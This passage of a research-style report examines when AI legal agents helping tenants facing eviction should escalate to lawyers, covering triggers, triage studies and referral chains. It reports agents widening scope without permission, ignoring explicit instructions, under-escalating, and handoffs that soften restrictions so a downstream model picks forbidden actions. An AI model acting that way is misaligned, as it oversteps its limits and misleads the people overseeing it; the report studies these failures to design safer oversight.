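All these rules optimize the average result, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing irreparable harm in each case. After 1,000 cases, the chance that it has harmed at least one person is 63%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning methods are designed to bring the average loss per decision down to zero, which still allows any number of harmful mistakes. They want the total chance of catastrophe to fall to zero instead.

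"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation is usually safe in similar ones, both the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help and its extra risk compared with the mentor can shrink towards zero. But this guarantee assumes that the mentor answers every time, so it would be undermined if experts left many handoffs unanswered.

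Testing is also unlikely to reveal how often rare harms happen. If an agent does no serious harm in 300 test cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 people a year in a service that handles 10,000 cases annually. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still cause harm once enough people use it. Their method forecasts some of these failures from the riskiest test questions. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes giving the worst outcomes more weight than a plain average would. This is an improvement, but the developer still has to estimate how bad and how common those outcomes are.

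For a few actions, a fixed limit is better than a calculation. A rule such as never accepting a settlement without a lawyer's approval holds even when the agent is confident but wrong, or when the lawyers are busy. Under the queueing rule, the agent would take more risks as the queue grew. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that neither reviewing an agent's actions nor being able to undo some of them can replace preventing the irreversible ones. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, the AI company Anthropic generally prefers judgment to strict rules, but sees a case for clear rules where errors are very serious or judgment may be unreliable.

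Fixed limits can also do harm. If the agent may never settle and no lawyer takes over, the tenant could miss a good offer. That risk is usually acceptable, because the tenant can still accept the offer personally or go to trial. Banning the agent from filing an answer without a lawyer would be much worse, because a tenant who files nothing loses by default. A fixed limit makes sense only where doing nothing is clearly safer than acting. When a deadline makes both acting and doing nothing irreversible, the developer has to compare the agent's chances with the lawyer's, using the completion rate for lawyers who can act before the deadline.

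## What should trigger a handoff

Under the rules for deferring, the agent compares its chances with a lawyer's, but it also has to recognise when to stop and make that comparison. Some escalation triggers depend on facts in the case file, such as a deadline three days away. Others depend on the person, who may be in danger or have misunderstood the last message, or on the agent's own doubt about what to do. Each kind needs its own detection method, and an agent can start checking for all of them when the person first arrives.

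### Screening at the start

A trial in Texas used a single question to identify patients who needed legal help urgently. Liaw, Northrup and colleagues (2023), in *Medical-Legal Partnership Effects on Mental Health, Health Care Use*, recruited low-income patients with possible legal problems at a primary care clinic, then referred half to free lawyers immediately and the other half six months later. Making people in urgent trouble wait would have been unethical, so the researchers first asked whether the patient's legal needs posed a significant and immediate risk of serious harm to the patient or close family. The question defined "immediate" as within the next several days and gave an eviction warning and a court date as examples. The researchers referred anyone who said yes straight to the lawyers and excluded them from the trial.

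Of the 938 people assessed, 658 declined to take part and another 109 were excluded for other reasons, mostly because they earned too much. Eleven of the remaining 171, or about 6%, reported an immediate risk. At least four of the 11 got help from the lawyers, and all four had problems related to eviction.

An agent could easily ask the same question, and the two examples make it easier to answer. But the answer depends on the person's own opinion of the risk. Among the 159 patients analysed, none of whom had reported an immediate risk, 45 were worried about losing their housing and 22 were concerned about someone's personal safety. Some of them may have been urgent cases that the question missed.

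A broader checklist has the opposite problem of flagging too many people. The clinic also asked about 25 possible needs, from mould to child custody, and patients reported nearly seven each on average. An agent that handed off every patient with a legal need would hand off almost all of them. Liaw and colleagues add that there is no validated tool for screening legal needs, so any checklist may flag many people wrongly and miss others.

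An agent can't rely on people to ask for a lawyer, because many don't see their problem as legal. In *What Really Drives Advice Seeking Behaviour?*, Pleasence, Balmer and Reimers (2011) showed 1,031 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday problems and let them choose any of six labels for each, including "legal", "private" and "bad luck". Almost 80% of answers about divorce included "legal", but just over 30% of those about homelessness did. For a fairly serious problem, their model predicts that 47% of people who see it as legal would choose a lawyer, compared with 8% of those who don't. The problems were hypothetical and the sample was younger and better educated than the public, so the shares may differ for real tenants.

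In *What makes a legal problem?*, Balmer, Denvir and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States to find out which features make people see a problem as legal. People were more likely to do so when more money was at stake. The type of problem also mattered, as did some combinations of who was at fault and who owed whom. In *What makes people think a problem is legal*, Balmer (2026) concludes that services should not depend on people recognising a legal problem before they ask for help.

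A tenant who opens a legal agent has already recognised that much, but she may not know which facts matter. If she found the court papers under her doormat, she may have grounds to challenge how they were delivered. An agent is more likely to discover this by asking how she got the papers than by asking whether she wants to contest service. The first questions can also help identify cases where a lawyer could change the outcome, as one of the Massachusetts legal aid offices tried to do.

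The agent also has to turn away cases it should not handle at all. In the *Outline of Issues* (2026) from Colorado's Legal Technology Advisory Committee, a subcommittee on AI and people without lawyers recommends narrow, well-tested tools over general legal advice. Each tool would answer a defined set of questions for a defined jurisdiction and decline anything else. It would check that it had enough facts before answering, and developers would set stricter limits for high-stakes fields such as family law and immigration. The outline lists points for discussion, and the courts have not adopted it as policy.

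When a tool declines a case, the subcommittee also wants it to connect the person to legal aid, a law school clinic or the court's self-help staff, because a disclaimer is not an effective referral. It also wants tools to raise rights and defences that users don't know to ask about. This makes a narrow scope harder to keep, because an agent that asks every tenant about repairs and how the papers arrived will uncover defences it can't handle and will need more handoffs. The screening should also be short. The subcommittee warns that only sophisticated users will benefit from a tool with too many warnings and mandatory steps.

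### Triggers during the case

A trigger can fail in two directions. Under-escalation means carrying on when the agent should have asked or handed off. Over-escalation means asking or handing off when it should have carried on. In an eviction, the main triggers might work like this:

| Trigger | How the agent detects it | How detection fails | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stage | Court notice or message from the landlord | Negotiation starts in a phone call | Under-escalation |
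| Near deadline | Date and method of delivery | The tenant misremembers either one | Either |
| Counterclaim | New filing in the court record | The agent cannot see the record | Under-escalation |
| Sum above a limit | Amount in the complaint | A small debt can cost someone a home | Either |
| Irreversible act | List of restricted actions | A harmful act looks clerical | Under-escalation |
| Danger | Direct question or the tenant's remarks | The tenant hides it or plays it down | Under-escalation |
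| Confusion | The tenant explains the next step back | The agent only asks if she understands | Under-escalation |
| Language | Question about reading and speaking | Short replies hide the difficulty | Under-escalation |
| Request for a human | Button or plain request | The tenant doesn't know she can ask | Under-escalation |
| Agent's own doubt | Confidence estimate, missing or conflicting facts | The agent is confident but wrong | Either, depending on the model |

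Triggers in the file are only as reliable as the facts behind them, though they look easy to detect. Suppose a tenant says she found the papers posted on her door when someone actually handed them to her. The agent will calculate her deadline about ten days too late, and she may lose by default. The agent should count from the earliest plausible date, even though this will sometimes bring in a lawyer sooner than necessary. The trigger also has to leave the lawyer time to act, so a handoff on the ninth of ten court days is probably useless.

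A new stage can begin without any court document. If the landlord texts "pay $500 by Friday and I'll drop it", the negotiation has started, and an agent that watches only the court record will miss it. A counterclaim is easier to spot because it is filed with the court. When a former tenant sues for her deposit, the landlord may sue her back for damage to the flat. She must then defend a case as well as bring one, and an agent with access to the record can stop as soon as the landlord files.

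A dollar threshold for handoffs is simple to apply but can select the wrong cases. With a threshold of $5,000, the agent would refer a tenant with a large, undisputed debt to a lawyer, but not a tenant about to lose her home over $900. The developer should base the threshold on everything the person could lose, including their home.

The developer can list in advance the irreversible actions the agent is forbidden to take, but the list has to be broad. The tenant in the illegal unit behind 123 Main Street could lose a defence by confirming her address in response to a request for admission. A rule that hands off only "difficult" requests would miss this one, so it's safer to hand off all requests for admission.

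The agent shouldn't rely on people to say they're confused, since the hotline callers rarely did. It can ask the tenant to explain in her own words what she will do next and by when. If she still gets it wrong after a second explanation, a person should call her. The agent should also ask directly about language, which was often missing from the hotlines' files.

A user's request for a human is the easiest trigger to recognise. The Colorado subcommittee suggests letting users ask for a human review of any output without explaining why. But offering a lawyer to everyone would produce many requests. At the Texas clinic, 64% of patients said they would like to speak with a lawyer about other legal issues. An agent could keep the option to ask for a human visible throughout, and suggest a lawyer only when another trigger applies.

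### Missed emergencies in health advice

Tests of health assistants provide the best evidence on whether AI can recognise danger, because doctors can agree beforehand which cases are emergencies. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advice that isn't urgent enough, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

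That 52% comes from only four descriptions. Two were of an asthma attack and accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other two were of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, the tool mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses.

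The error rate also depends on the format of the test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four descriptions to six other models. In the original format, which required choosing one of four letters, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the models answered a patient-style message in ordinary prose, the figure was 50%. But all of those inadequate answers recommended same-day care, and the scoring had no category between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". Many of the prose answers also told the patient to check something that would change the advice, which a single-message test can't follow up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself. Its errors on the asthma case are still worrying, but 52% is a poor estimate of how often health assistants in general miss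 emergencies.

Larger samples of emergencies give lower figures. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Of all their wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. In the missed emergencies, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but gave less urgent advice because there was no active suicidal intent or other standard sign of an emergency. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. None of the studies it covers reported serious harm caused by the AI.

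The asthma and psychiatric cases both suggest that the models are good at recognising standard signs of an emergency but worse at predicting how a situation will develop. A legal agent might likewise react to the word "lockout" but miss the risk to a tenant whose landlord has begun turning up at night.

Reassuring details can also suppress a warning. ChatGPT Health sometimes shows a banner with a crisis line number. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. In borderline cases, the tool changed its advice in 13% of responses when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when they had not. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Tenants often hear similar reassurance, such as a landlord telling them to ignore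 the court papers because everything will be fine. The agent should treat the deadline as running until the court's record shows the case is over.

### Agents that carry on without asking

Users of AI agents complain more about agents that overstep than about agents that ask too often. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Many of the posts were about coding. An AI classifier found 4,367 posts about agents that had handled a task in a way the user didn't want, and these posts described 6,623 separate failures:

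| Failure | Number | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned widening of scope | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | 276 | 4.2% |
| Over-escalation | 81 | 1.2% |

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many tasks the same users' agents completed without trouble. People also tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences, and they can only report failures they notice. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users examples of failures and asked which they had encountered, the answers were unrelated to how common each failure was on Reddit.

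Both kinds of escalation error may be under-reported. Users in the survey rated over-escalation as one of the least serious failures, so they may seldom post about it. They considered under-escalation more serious but hard to notice. The posts contain more than three complaints about under-escalation for every one about over-escalation, but the true ratio could be quite different.

Controlled tests are better evidence that AI systems ask too little. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models a patient's account in stages, as the patient might reveal it in a conversation. At 74 points in the test, the right response was to ask for more information before recommending any care. The models did so in only 19.0% of their responses at those points. A short instruction to be safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to tell the patient to see a doctor,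 which sounds cautious but may end the conversation before an important symptom comes up.

An agent that helps tenants facing eviction could make the same mistake by answering a vague message about "papers from the court" with advice to find a lawyer. Asking when the papers arrived might show whether the tenant has two days or two weeks left, and so how urgent the handoff is.

*DelegationBench (2026)* tested models on 156 invented scenarios in which an agent might need its user's permission. Every model stopped to ask less often when it was doing the task than when it was only judging whether a proposed action was acceptable. A developer who tests an agent by describing a situation and asking whether it should escalate will therefore probably overestimate how often it will escalate during a task.

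Agents also handle contradictory information poorly. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents (2026)* tested agents built on open-weight models on simulated healthcare tasks, using both clean records and ones with missing, outdated or conflicting information. The agents were accurate with clean records but often failed to escalate when the records were flawed. Some answered as if there were no conflict, while others hedged without handing off. They handled outdated summaries much better than contradictions. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty sometimes made the results worse.

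The agent's stated confidence is also a poor trigger. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 96% of responses, including all 23 missed emergencies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that whether a model does one or the other can depend on the subject. So a trigger based on confidence could produce too few handoffs in one service and too many in another.

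A developer can replace part of this trigger with checks for specific problems. If the tenant says someone handed her the papers on Monday, but the landlord swore in a statement that they were posted on her door the Friday before, the agent should stop and resolve the conflict however confident it is. Training can help too. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) (2026)* gave agents software and database tasks that each had three to five gaps only a human could fill. After training that rewarded useful questions, the agents found more gaps, asked fewer pointless questions and completed more tasks.

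### Fixed rules, judgement and false alarms

Fixed rules don't depend on the model's confidence, but they cover only what the developer thought of. The healthcare audit found that simple detectors became unreliable when the wording was unfamiliar. In a very small comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the rule-based symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service missed one of five emergencies, a sudden rise in eye pressure, for which it recommended a call with a nurse. ChatGPT and Gemini both caught it, but both rated a kidney infection as more urgent than it was, a mistake the symptom checker did not make.

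The two methods make different mistakes, so a service can use both. The model should be able to add a handoff but never cancel one that a fixed rule requires. If the tenant's deadline is three days away, the agent contacts a lawyer even if it judges the case simple. If no rule applies but the tenant mentions that her landlord has a key and frightens her, the agent can still call for help.

The main objection to combining the methods is that it will produce so many handoffs that experts stop taking them seriously. Hospitals have had this problem with alerts for years. Hua and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode a large share of automated medication warnings, and other research describing alarm fatigue as a danger to patients.

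Their own results show how quickly false alarms can build up. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of urgent cases and wrongly recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the others. Gemini Pro missed 37.3% and raised a false alarm in 6.0%. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users have an urgent problem:

| Model | Urgent cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
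| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 157 | 22% |
| Gemini Pro | 31 | 57 | 35% |

*Illustrative figures based on the error rates in CARE-Bench.*

GPT-5.5 would find 14 more urgent cases than Gemini Pro but raise 100 more false alarms. The extra alarms may be worth checking, because about 12% of them would be real. With the numbers used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, an alarm is worth checking whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being real. But this assumes that the reviewer checks the two-hundredth alarm as carefully as the first.

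The objection is much weaker against triggers that depend on facts in the file. A deadline produces one alarm per case, and a settlement offer is usually easy to verify. Most false alarms will probably come from the model's judgements about danger, confusion and its own uncertainty. The agent can check many of these by asking the tenant a question before it involves a lawyer. It can also label each handoff by urgency, so a lawyer sees tomorrow's deadline before a possible misunderstanding about a form.

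The developer should record how often each trigger leads the expert to change something. A trigger that almost never does is probably wasting the expert's time, and the developer can narrow or remove it, unless it is meant to catch rare but severe harm. For example, it is worth a lawyer's time to read 20 proposed settlements to stop one that would have made a tenant lose her home.

### Putting the limits in writing

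Developers often leave an agent's limits scattered across its instructions and code, where a lawyer or doctor can't easily check them. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a written policy that sorts actions into three levels. Its main example is a system that prepares patients to leave hospital. The system may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists without approval. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician has to approve them. It may never sign the discharge order or change a standing prescription.

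The policy also sets conditions under which the system must stop or hand off to a person. In the hospital example, it stops if missing information in the chart remains unresolved for two hours. It passes conflicts, such as one between its medication and insurance agents, to a clinician after a set number of attempts to resolve them. Before writing the policy, the developer must justify using an agent at all by naming a measurable benefit. For the hospital, the benefit was a cut of at least 20% in delays or medication errors over 90 patients. Arora and colleagues developed the policy with two experienced practitioners, but nobody has yet tested it on a working system.

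A version for the eviction agent might look like this:

| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the papers, calculate the deadline, collect documents, draft the answer and request a lawyer. File the signed answer if the deadline is close and no lawyer has accepted the case. |
| May only suggest | Which defences to raise, whether to ask for a jury and what to offer the landlord. The tenant or a lawyer decides. |
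| Must hand off | Replies to requests for admission, acceptance of a settlement, a motion to quash or a demurrer, and any report of danger. |

The actions in the last row need more than a ban. If the developer only forbids the agent to answer a request for admissions, the five days may run out before anyone answers. For each of these actions, the policy should therefore name the person who takes over, set a time limit for their response and specify what the agent does while it waits.

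Agents often leave out the first of these. Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, ran 120 simulations of healthcare tasks with worsening equipment, patient and staffing problems. By the hardest stage, the agents planned to seek human help in all 120 runs, but they made a concrete request to an identifiable role or team in only 62. For the eviction agent, "get legal advice" would be too vague. The policy should have it ask, for example, the legal aid office's duty lawyer to check a particular reply by 3 p.m. on Thursday.

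The agent may also ignore a written policy. In the Reddit posts, ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure, at 13.0%. Where possible, the developer should build the limits into the software, for example by blocking any settlement form that a lawyer hasn't approved. This works for forms and filings, but a tenant can also accept an offer in a text message that the agent drafted. Software can't block that as easily, so the agent still has to recognise that "Friday works, thanks" may commit the tenant to a deal.

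## Getting the person and the case to the expert

A written policy can specify which lawyer the agent should ask and by when, but the tenant may still never get that lawyer's help. She has to agree to the handoff, she and the lawyer have to make contact, the lawyer has to accept the case, and somebody has to finish the work. A handoff can fail at any of these four steps, and services that refer people to other helpers often lose about half of them along the way.

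Most of the published figures come from clinics that refer patients to non-medical help, such as food banks and housing advice. *Patient Referral Failures* (Mantel and Fowler, 2022) collects some of them. In three British studies, 42% to 48% of referred patients attended the service. In American primary care programmes, 32% to 64% enrolled in a service or at least contacted it. Someone who makes contact may still get no help, so the American figures probably overstate how many patients were helped.

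### Giving a name or making an appointment

The body that funded legal advice in England and Wales once defined three levels of handoff. In signposting, the adviser gives the client a directory or a phone number and the client does the rest. In active signposting, the adviser first works out with the client which provider would suit. In a referral, the adviser contacts the other provider, makes an appointment and sends the client's records. This is a warm handoff, where the sender puts the person directly in touch with the expert.

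In *An Anatomy of Access*, Moorhead and Sherr (2002) tested what clients got when they took a problem to a provider with no specialist contract in that field. People posing as clients approached 294 law firms and advice agencies, each with a fairly pressing problem that a competent adviser should have recognised as needing a specialist.

| What happened | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Adviser pointed the client to an appropriate provider | 35–40% |
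| Adviser pointed the client to a less appropriate provider | 35–40% |
| Client had severe trouble getting access at all | 12% |
| Adviser gave poor advice and did not send the client on | about 12% |
| Adviser gave good enough advice and did not send the client on | 6% |

No adviser made a referral. In 7% of visits, the client came away with advice that seemed likely to damage the case.

The absence of referrals was less serious than it looks, because the rules at the time required only signposting. Moorhead and Sherr also thought their method unsuitable for testing anything more. Advisers tend to refer a client after substantial work, and an actor with an invented problem could not let them get that far. The study also stopped once the adviser had named another provider, so it can't show how many real clients would have gone there. The rates from the clinics suggest that many would not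 have.

Earlier guidance recommended a referral instead of signposting in four situations: the client had special needs, the adviser had already done significant work, the next provider would need information from the first, or nobody knew whether that provider was taking new clients. An agent that hands over a half-finished eviction case will nearly always meet the second and third conditions, and often the fourth. By that standard, it should never just give the tenant a phone number, which is roughly what the hotlines did when they told callers to hire a lawyer.

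Advisers also tended to refer cases too late. In earlier research on publicly funded advice, Moorhead, Sherr and others found that providers had referred just over 1% of the cases they closed. Lawyers who reviewed the files thought that in 17% of them the provider should have handled referral better. Advisers had spent longer than average on the cases they referred, which suggests that they referred a case only when it was clearly beyond their ability. An agent has less reason to delay, because it can ask for a lawyer on the first day and keep working.

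### Where referrals to lawyers fail

Mantel and Fowler themselves studied medical-legal partnerships, in which a hospital or clinic works with lawyers who help patients with problems such as bad housing or a refused benefit. The Texas screening trial took place in one of these partnerships. Mantel and Fowler interviewed 31 lawyers, clinicians, social workers and other staff between November 2018 and March 2019. Two of the lawyers said that half of their referrals never became cases. Another interviewee received 140 to 150 referrals, which led to 60 or 70 cases.

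Some patients never agree to see a lawyer. They distrust lawyers, don't understand what a lawyer would do, or fear the consequences, such as deportation for undocumented immigrants. One patient, who was used to covering her windows with cartons, turned down help with her housing because her rent was low and she had nowhere else to go if the landlord threw her out. She may have been right to refuse. A developer who counts every refusal as a failure, and trains the agent to change people's minds, could push someone like her into a dispute she has good reason to avoid.

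More patients agree and then drop out. One lawyer said that a legal problem can seem small to someone who has cancer and no money. Others are too depressed to follow anything through, can't get to the office, or lose their phone service because they can't pay the bill. Phone appointments don't always help. One lawyer said that patients who couldn't take time off work tended to miss the calls too. Lawyers also give up fairly quickly. One described calling twice, leaving two voicemails and moving on.

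Even when the two speak, the lawyer may have to turn the tenant down. Many partnerships have too few lawyers. Some lawyers lack experience in the relevant field, and some have funders who forbid them to help people above a certain income or without legal immigration status. Reminders to the tenant won't prevent these refusals, but the developer can prevent many of them by collecting each office's rules and having the agent check the tenant against them before it asks the office to take the case.

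The interviewees suggested remedies for most of these problems:

| Link | Why it fails | What the interviewees suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The person agrees | Fear or distrust of lawyers, or not knowing what they do | A trusted member of staff explains that the first meeting is only a talk and that the lawyer will do nothing without permission |
| They make contact | Illness, depression or more urgent problems | Staff tell the lawyer to hold off until the patient is ready |
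| They make contact | No transport or time off | The lawyer sees patients at the clinic, ideally during a medical visit |
| They make contact | Dead phone numbers, or patients who ignore unknown callers | Staff pass on several numbers and addresses, and the lawyer calls from a number like the clinic's |
| They make contact | The lawyer is slow to call | Paralegals or law students make the first call |
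| The expert accepts | Too few lawyers, or the wrong expertise | Volunteer lawyers take some of the cases |
| The expert accepts | Funders' restrictions | The clinic works with several legal offices or finds other funding |

These are professionals' opinions. Mantel and Fowler acknowledge that they interviewed no patients, and they did not measure whether the remedies worked. The staff could say more about people who came back and explained themselves than about people who never returned. A children's clinic study that Mantel and Fowler cite offers some support, since referrals succeeded more often when a community health worker followed up within 30 days. But families who are easy to reach within a month may be more likely to succeed anyway. Personal help also doesn't always work, and in another study they cite, fewer than a third of the immigrant families who accepted a navigator's help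 went on to use the services.

Several interviewees thought timing mattered most. They wanted to reach patients on the day those patients were ready to deal with the problem, and one said the lawyer should be "an elevator ride away, not a bus and a train ride away". An agent can do something similar by calling the lawyer's office while the tenant is still in the conversation, adding her to the call, and staying on until someone has booked an appointment. If the office is closed, the agent can book the first slot online and tell her when the office will call and from which number. It should also explain that the lawyer works for a separate organisation. Partnerships deliberately make the lawyer look like part of the clinic, which reassures people, but a tenant who is afraid of who might see her details needs to know who will receive them.

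### How small losses add up

Suppose that each of the four links holds 85% of the time among the people who reach it. The share of handoffs that lead to finished work is then

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.52.

Nearly half of the tenants would not get finished help, although no single step looks bad. The completion rate in the decision rule would be about 61%, but it counts only the first three steps, up to the lawyer's acceptance.

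A partnership that loses about one person in five at each of the three links will lose about half of its referrals before a case opens. Everyone involved could still believe that their own part was going reasonably well.

| Change to the chain | Handoffs that lead to finished work |
|---|---|
| All four links at 85% | 52% |
| One link improved to 95% | 58% |
| All four improved to 95% | 81% |
| One link down to 50%, the rest at 85% | 31% |

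*Illustrative figures.*

A developer who improves the wording of the offer, so that 95% of tenants agree instead of 85%, will gain six points. If the lawyers can take only half of the people who reach them, money is better spent on increasing the lawyers' capacity. Sending more tenants to a fixed number of lawyers would increase the share who are turned away.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Imagine that half of the tenants get through each link 95% of the time, and the other half, who have unreliable phones or little English, get through 75% of the time. The service would complete 57% of its handoffs overall, but 81% for the first group and 32% for the second. This is probably closer to real life than a uniform 85%, given how badly the hotline callers with little schooling or no income did. The developer should therefore record the rate at each link separately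 for the groups most likely to struggle.

To do that, someone has to combine the sender's and the receiver's records. *Powering up support*, from the debt charity StepChange, describes a study of people whom British energy suppliers had referred to debt advice. A research centre at the University of Bristol, working with StepChange and the energy regulator Ofgem, analysed three years of the charity's client data, surveyed and interviewed clients, and held four workshops that included people from the energy sector. Using both records and interviews is a good way to find out where people drop out and why. But a charity's client data alone miss everyone who never became a client. An agent's developer has more to work with, because the agent has a record of whom it tried to hand off and the court's record shows what happened to the case. Only the steps in between, contact and acceptance, depend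 on what the lawyer's office reports.

### What the lawyer needs to receive

The handoff has to get both the tenant and the details of the case to the lawyer. A lawyer who gets only a name and the word "eviction" has to start again, with less time left than the agent had.

*Agentic Metacognition*, a design for an agent that predicts its own failures, has the agent send everything it has. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) lists the full conversation, the user's original request, any partial results and the state of the task when the agent stopped. The agent adds a readable summary of what it was trying to do and which trigger made it stop, so that the user never has to repeat herself. For a lawyer this is probably too much. The lawyers for the day in Massachusetts had 10 to 25 minutes to learn the facts of a case, and a transcript of a week's messages would take longer than that to read. The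 transcript should be available, but a single page should come first:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Stay in the flat. Failing that, two months to move. |
| Facts and their sources | The tenant says someone handed her the papers on Monday 2 March. The landlord's sworn statement says he posted and mailed them on Friday 27 February. |
| Work done | The agent has drafted the answer but not filed it, collected photographs of the ceiling, and applied for rent relief. |
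| Deadlines | The answer is due on Monday 16 March by the tenant's account, and later by the landlord's. |
| Reason for the handoff | The conflict over delivery may support a motion to quash. |
| Open questions | Did anyone else at the address take the papers? Has the landlord made an offer by phone? |

The sources matter as much as the facts. If the page gave 2 March as the date the tenant received the papers but cited no source, the lawyer would have no reason to look at the landlord's statement and might miss the one point that made the agent stop. The open questions show her what the agent hasn't established, so she doesn't assume there was no phone offer just because the page doesn't mention one.

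Hospitals face the same problem at every change of shift. Many use a routine called I-PASS, in which the outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and plans for what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. The I-PASS study, published in 2014, found fewer medical errors after hospitals introduced the routine together with staff training. This is encouraging for structured handoffs, although the training may explain some of the improvement. The study doesn't address the earlier links, because the next shift is already in the building and has to take the patients.

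The read-back is the part that software most often lacks. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) looked at how three commercial products pass a conversation from an AI agent to a member of staff. Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce send the conversation history, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary. They found no evidence that any of the three products checks whether the staff member has understood what arrived. They propose a "tested handover", in which the receivers explain what they are taking on, apply what they have learned and name any open questions. They illustrate their approach only with hypothetical cases, and note that a good read-back doesn't prove a thorough understanding.

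To accept the case, the lawyer could type in the next deadline and the step she plans to take, in fields the agent has left blank. This would catch the most dangerous mistakes without a long quiz, which a busy lawyer would rightly resent. If she enters 23 March and the agent has 16 March, at least one date is wrong, and she can see the mismatch while there is still time to fix it.

The agent shouldn't send the whole file before the lawyer accepts the case. The lawyer's office first has to check whether it already acts for the landlord, and if it does, the file would show the landlord's lawyers the weak points in the tenant's case. The lawyer can decide from a short request that gives the names of both sides, the court, the type of case, its stage and the deadline. The agent can send the rest once the lawyer accepts, if the tenant has agreed to share it.

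### Errors that travel with the summary

A lawyer with ten minutes for a case will rely mostly on the agent's description of it. If the agent has left out or softened a fact, the lawyer's advice may not fit the tenant's actual case.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how this happens when one AI model hands work to another. In each of 1,296 runs, a model reviewed an office task and correctly found a reason to stop. For example, a company wanted to send out a summary that lacked a required security approval. A model then wrote a handoff, and another model used it to choose the next step without seeing the full rules. In the example, the handoff still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality, and the last model asked to send the summary.

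| How the handoff treated the restriction | No longer binding in the handoff | Next model chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it over directly | 0% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left it for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The third row should worry anyone who builds a legal agent, because it is natural to write a handoff that leaves a problem for the next person to sort out. A responsible-sounding note like "A lawyer should look at the address question" omits the instruction not to admit to living at 123 Main Street until a lawyer has checked whether the unit is illegal.

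Sun and colleagues then tried two repairs on 64 of the handoffs, which had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full restriction reduced this to zero. Telling the next model to check that it had permission reduced it to 1.6%, but left the handoff as misleading as before. Similarly, if a legal service's software blocked any settlement that a lawyer hadn't approved, it would prevent that one act, but the lawyer would still be relying on a misleading file for the rest of her advice to the tenant.

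The wording of the restriction mattered more than its completeness. A full restriction had four parts: an order to stop, the condition for going on, the person who can lift the restriction, and a safe alternative in the meantime. When the researchers put back everything except the order to stop, the next model still chose a forbidden action 7.0% of the time. When they left out any one of the other parts, it never did. An agent could keep these four parts in fixed fields that no model may rephrase. For the address, they might read:

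- **Stop:** do not answer the request for admissions.
- **Until:** a lawyer has checked whether the unit is legal.
- **Who can lift this:** the lawyer who accepts the case.
- **Meanwhile:** collect photographs of the entrance and any letters addressed to 123½.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger to a legal service. The tasks were artificial, and most of the conditions pushed the writer towards a particular kind of distortion. The model that received the handoff was also told to treat it as authoritative and to carry on if it contained only a caveat. A lawyer has no such instructions, and would recognise that an unanswered request for admissions is dangerous however casually the agent mentions it.

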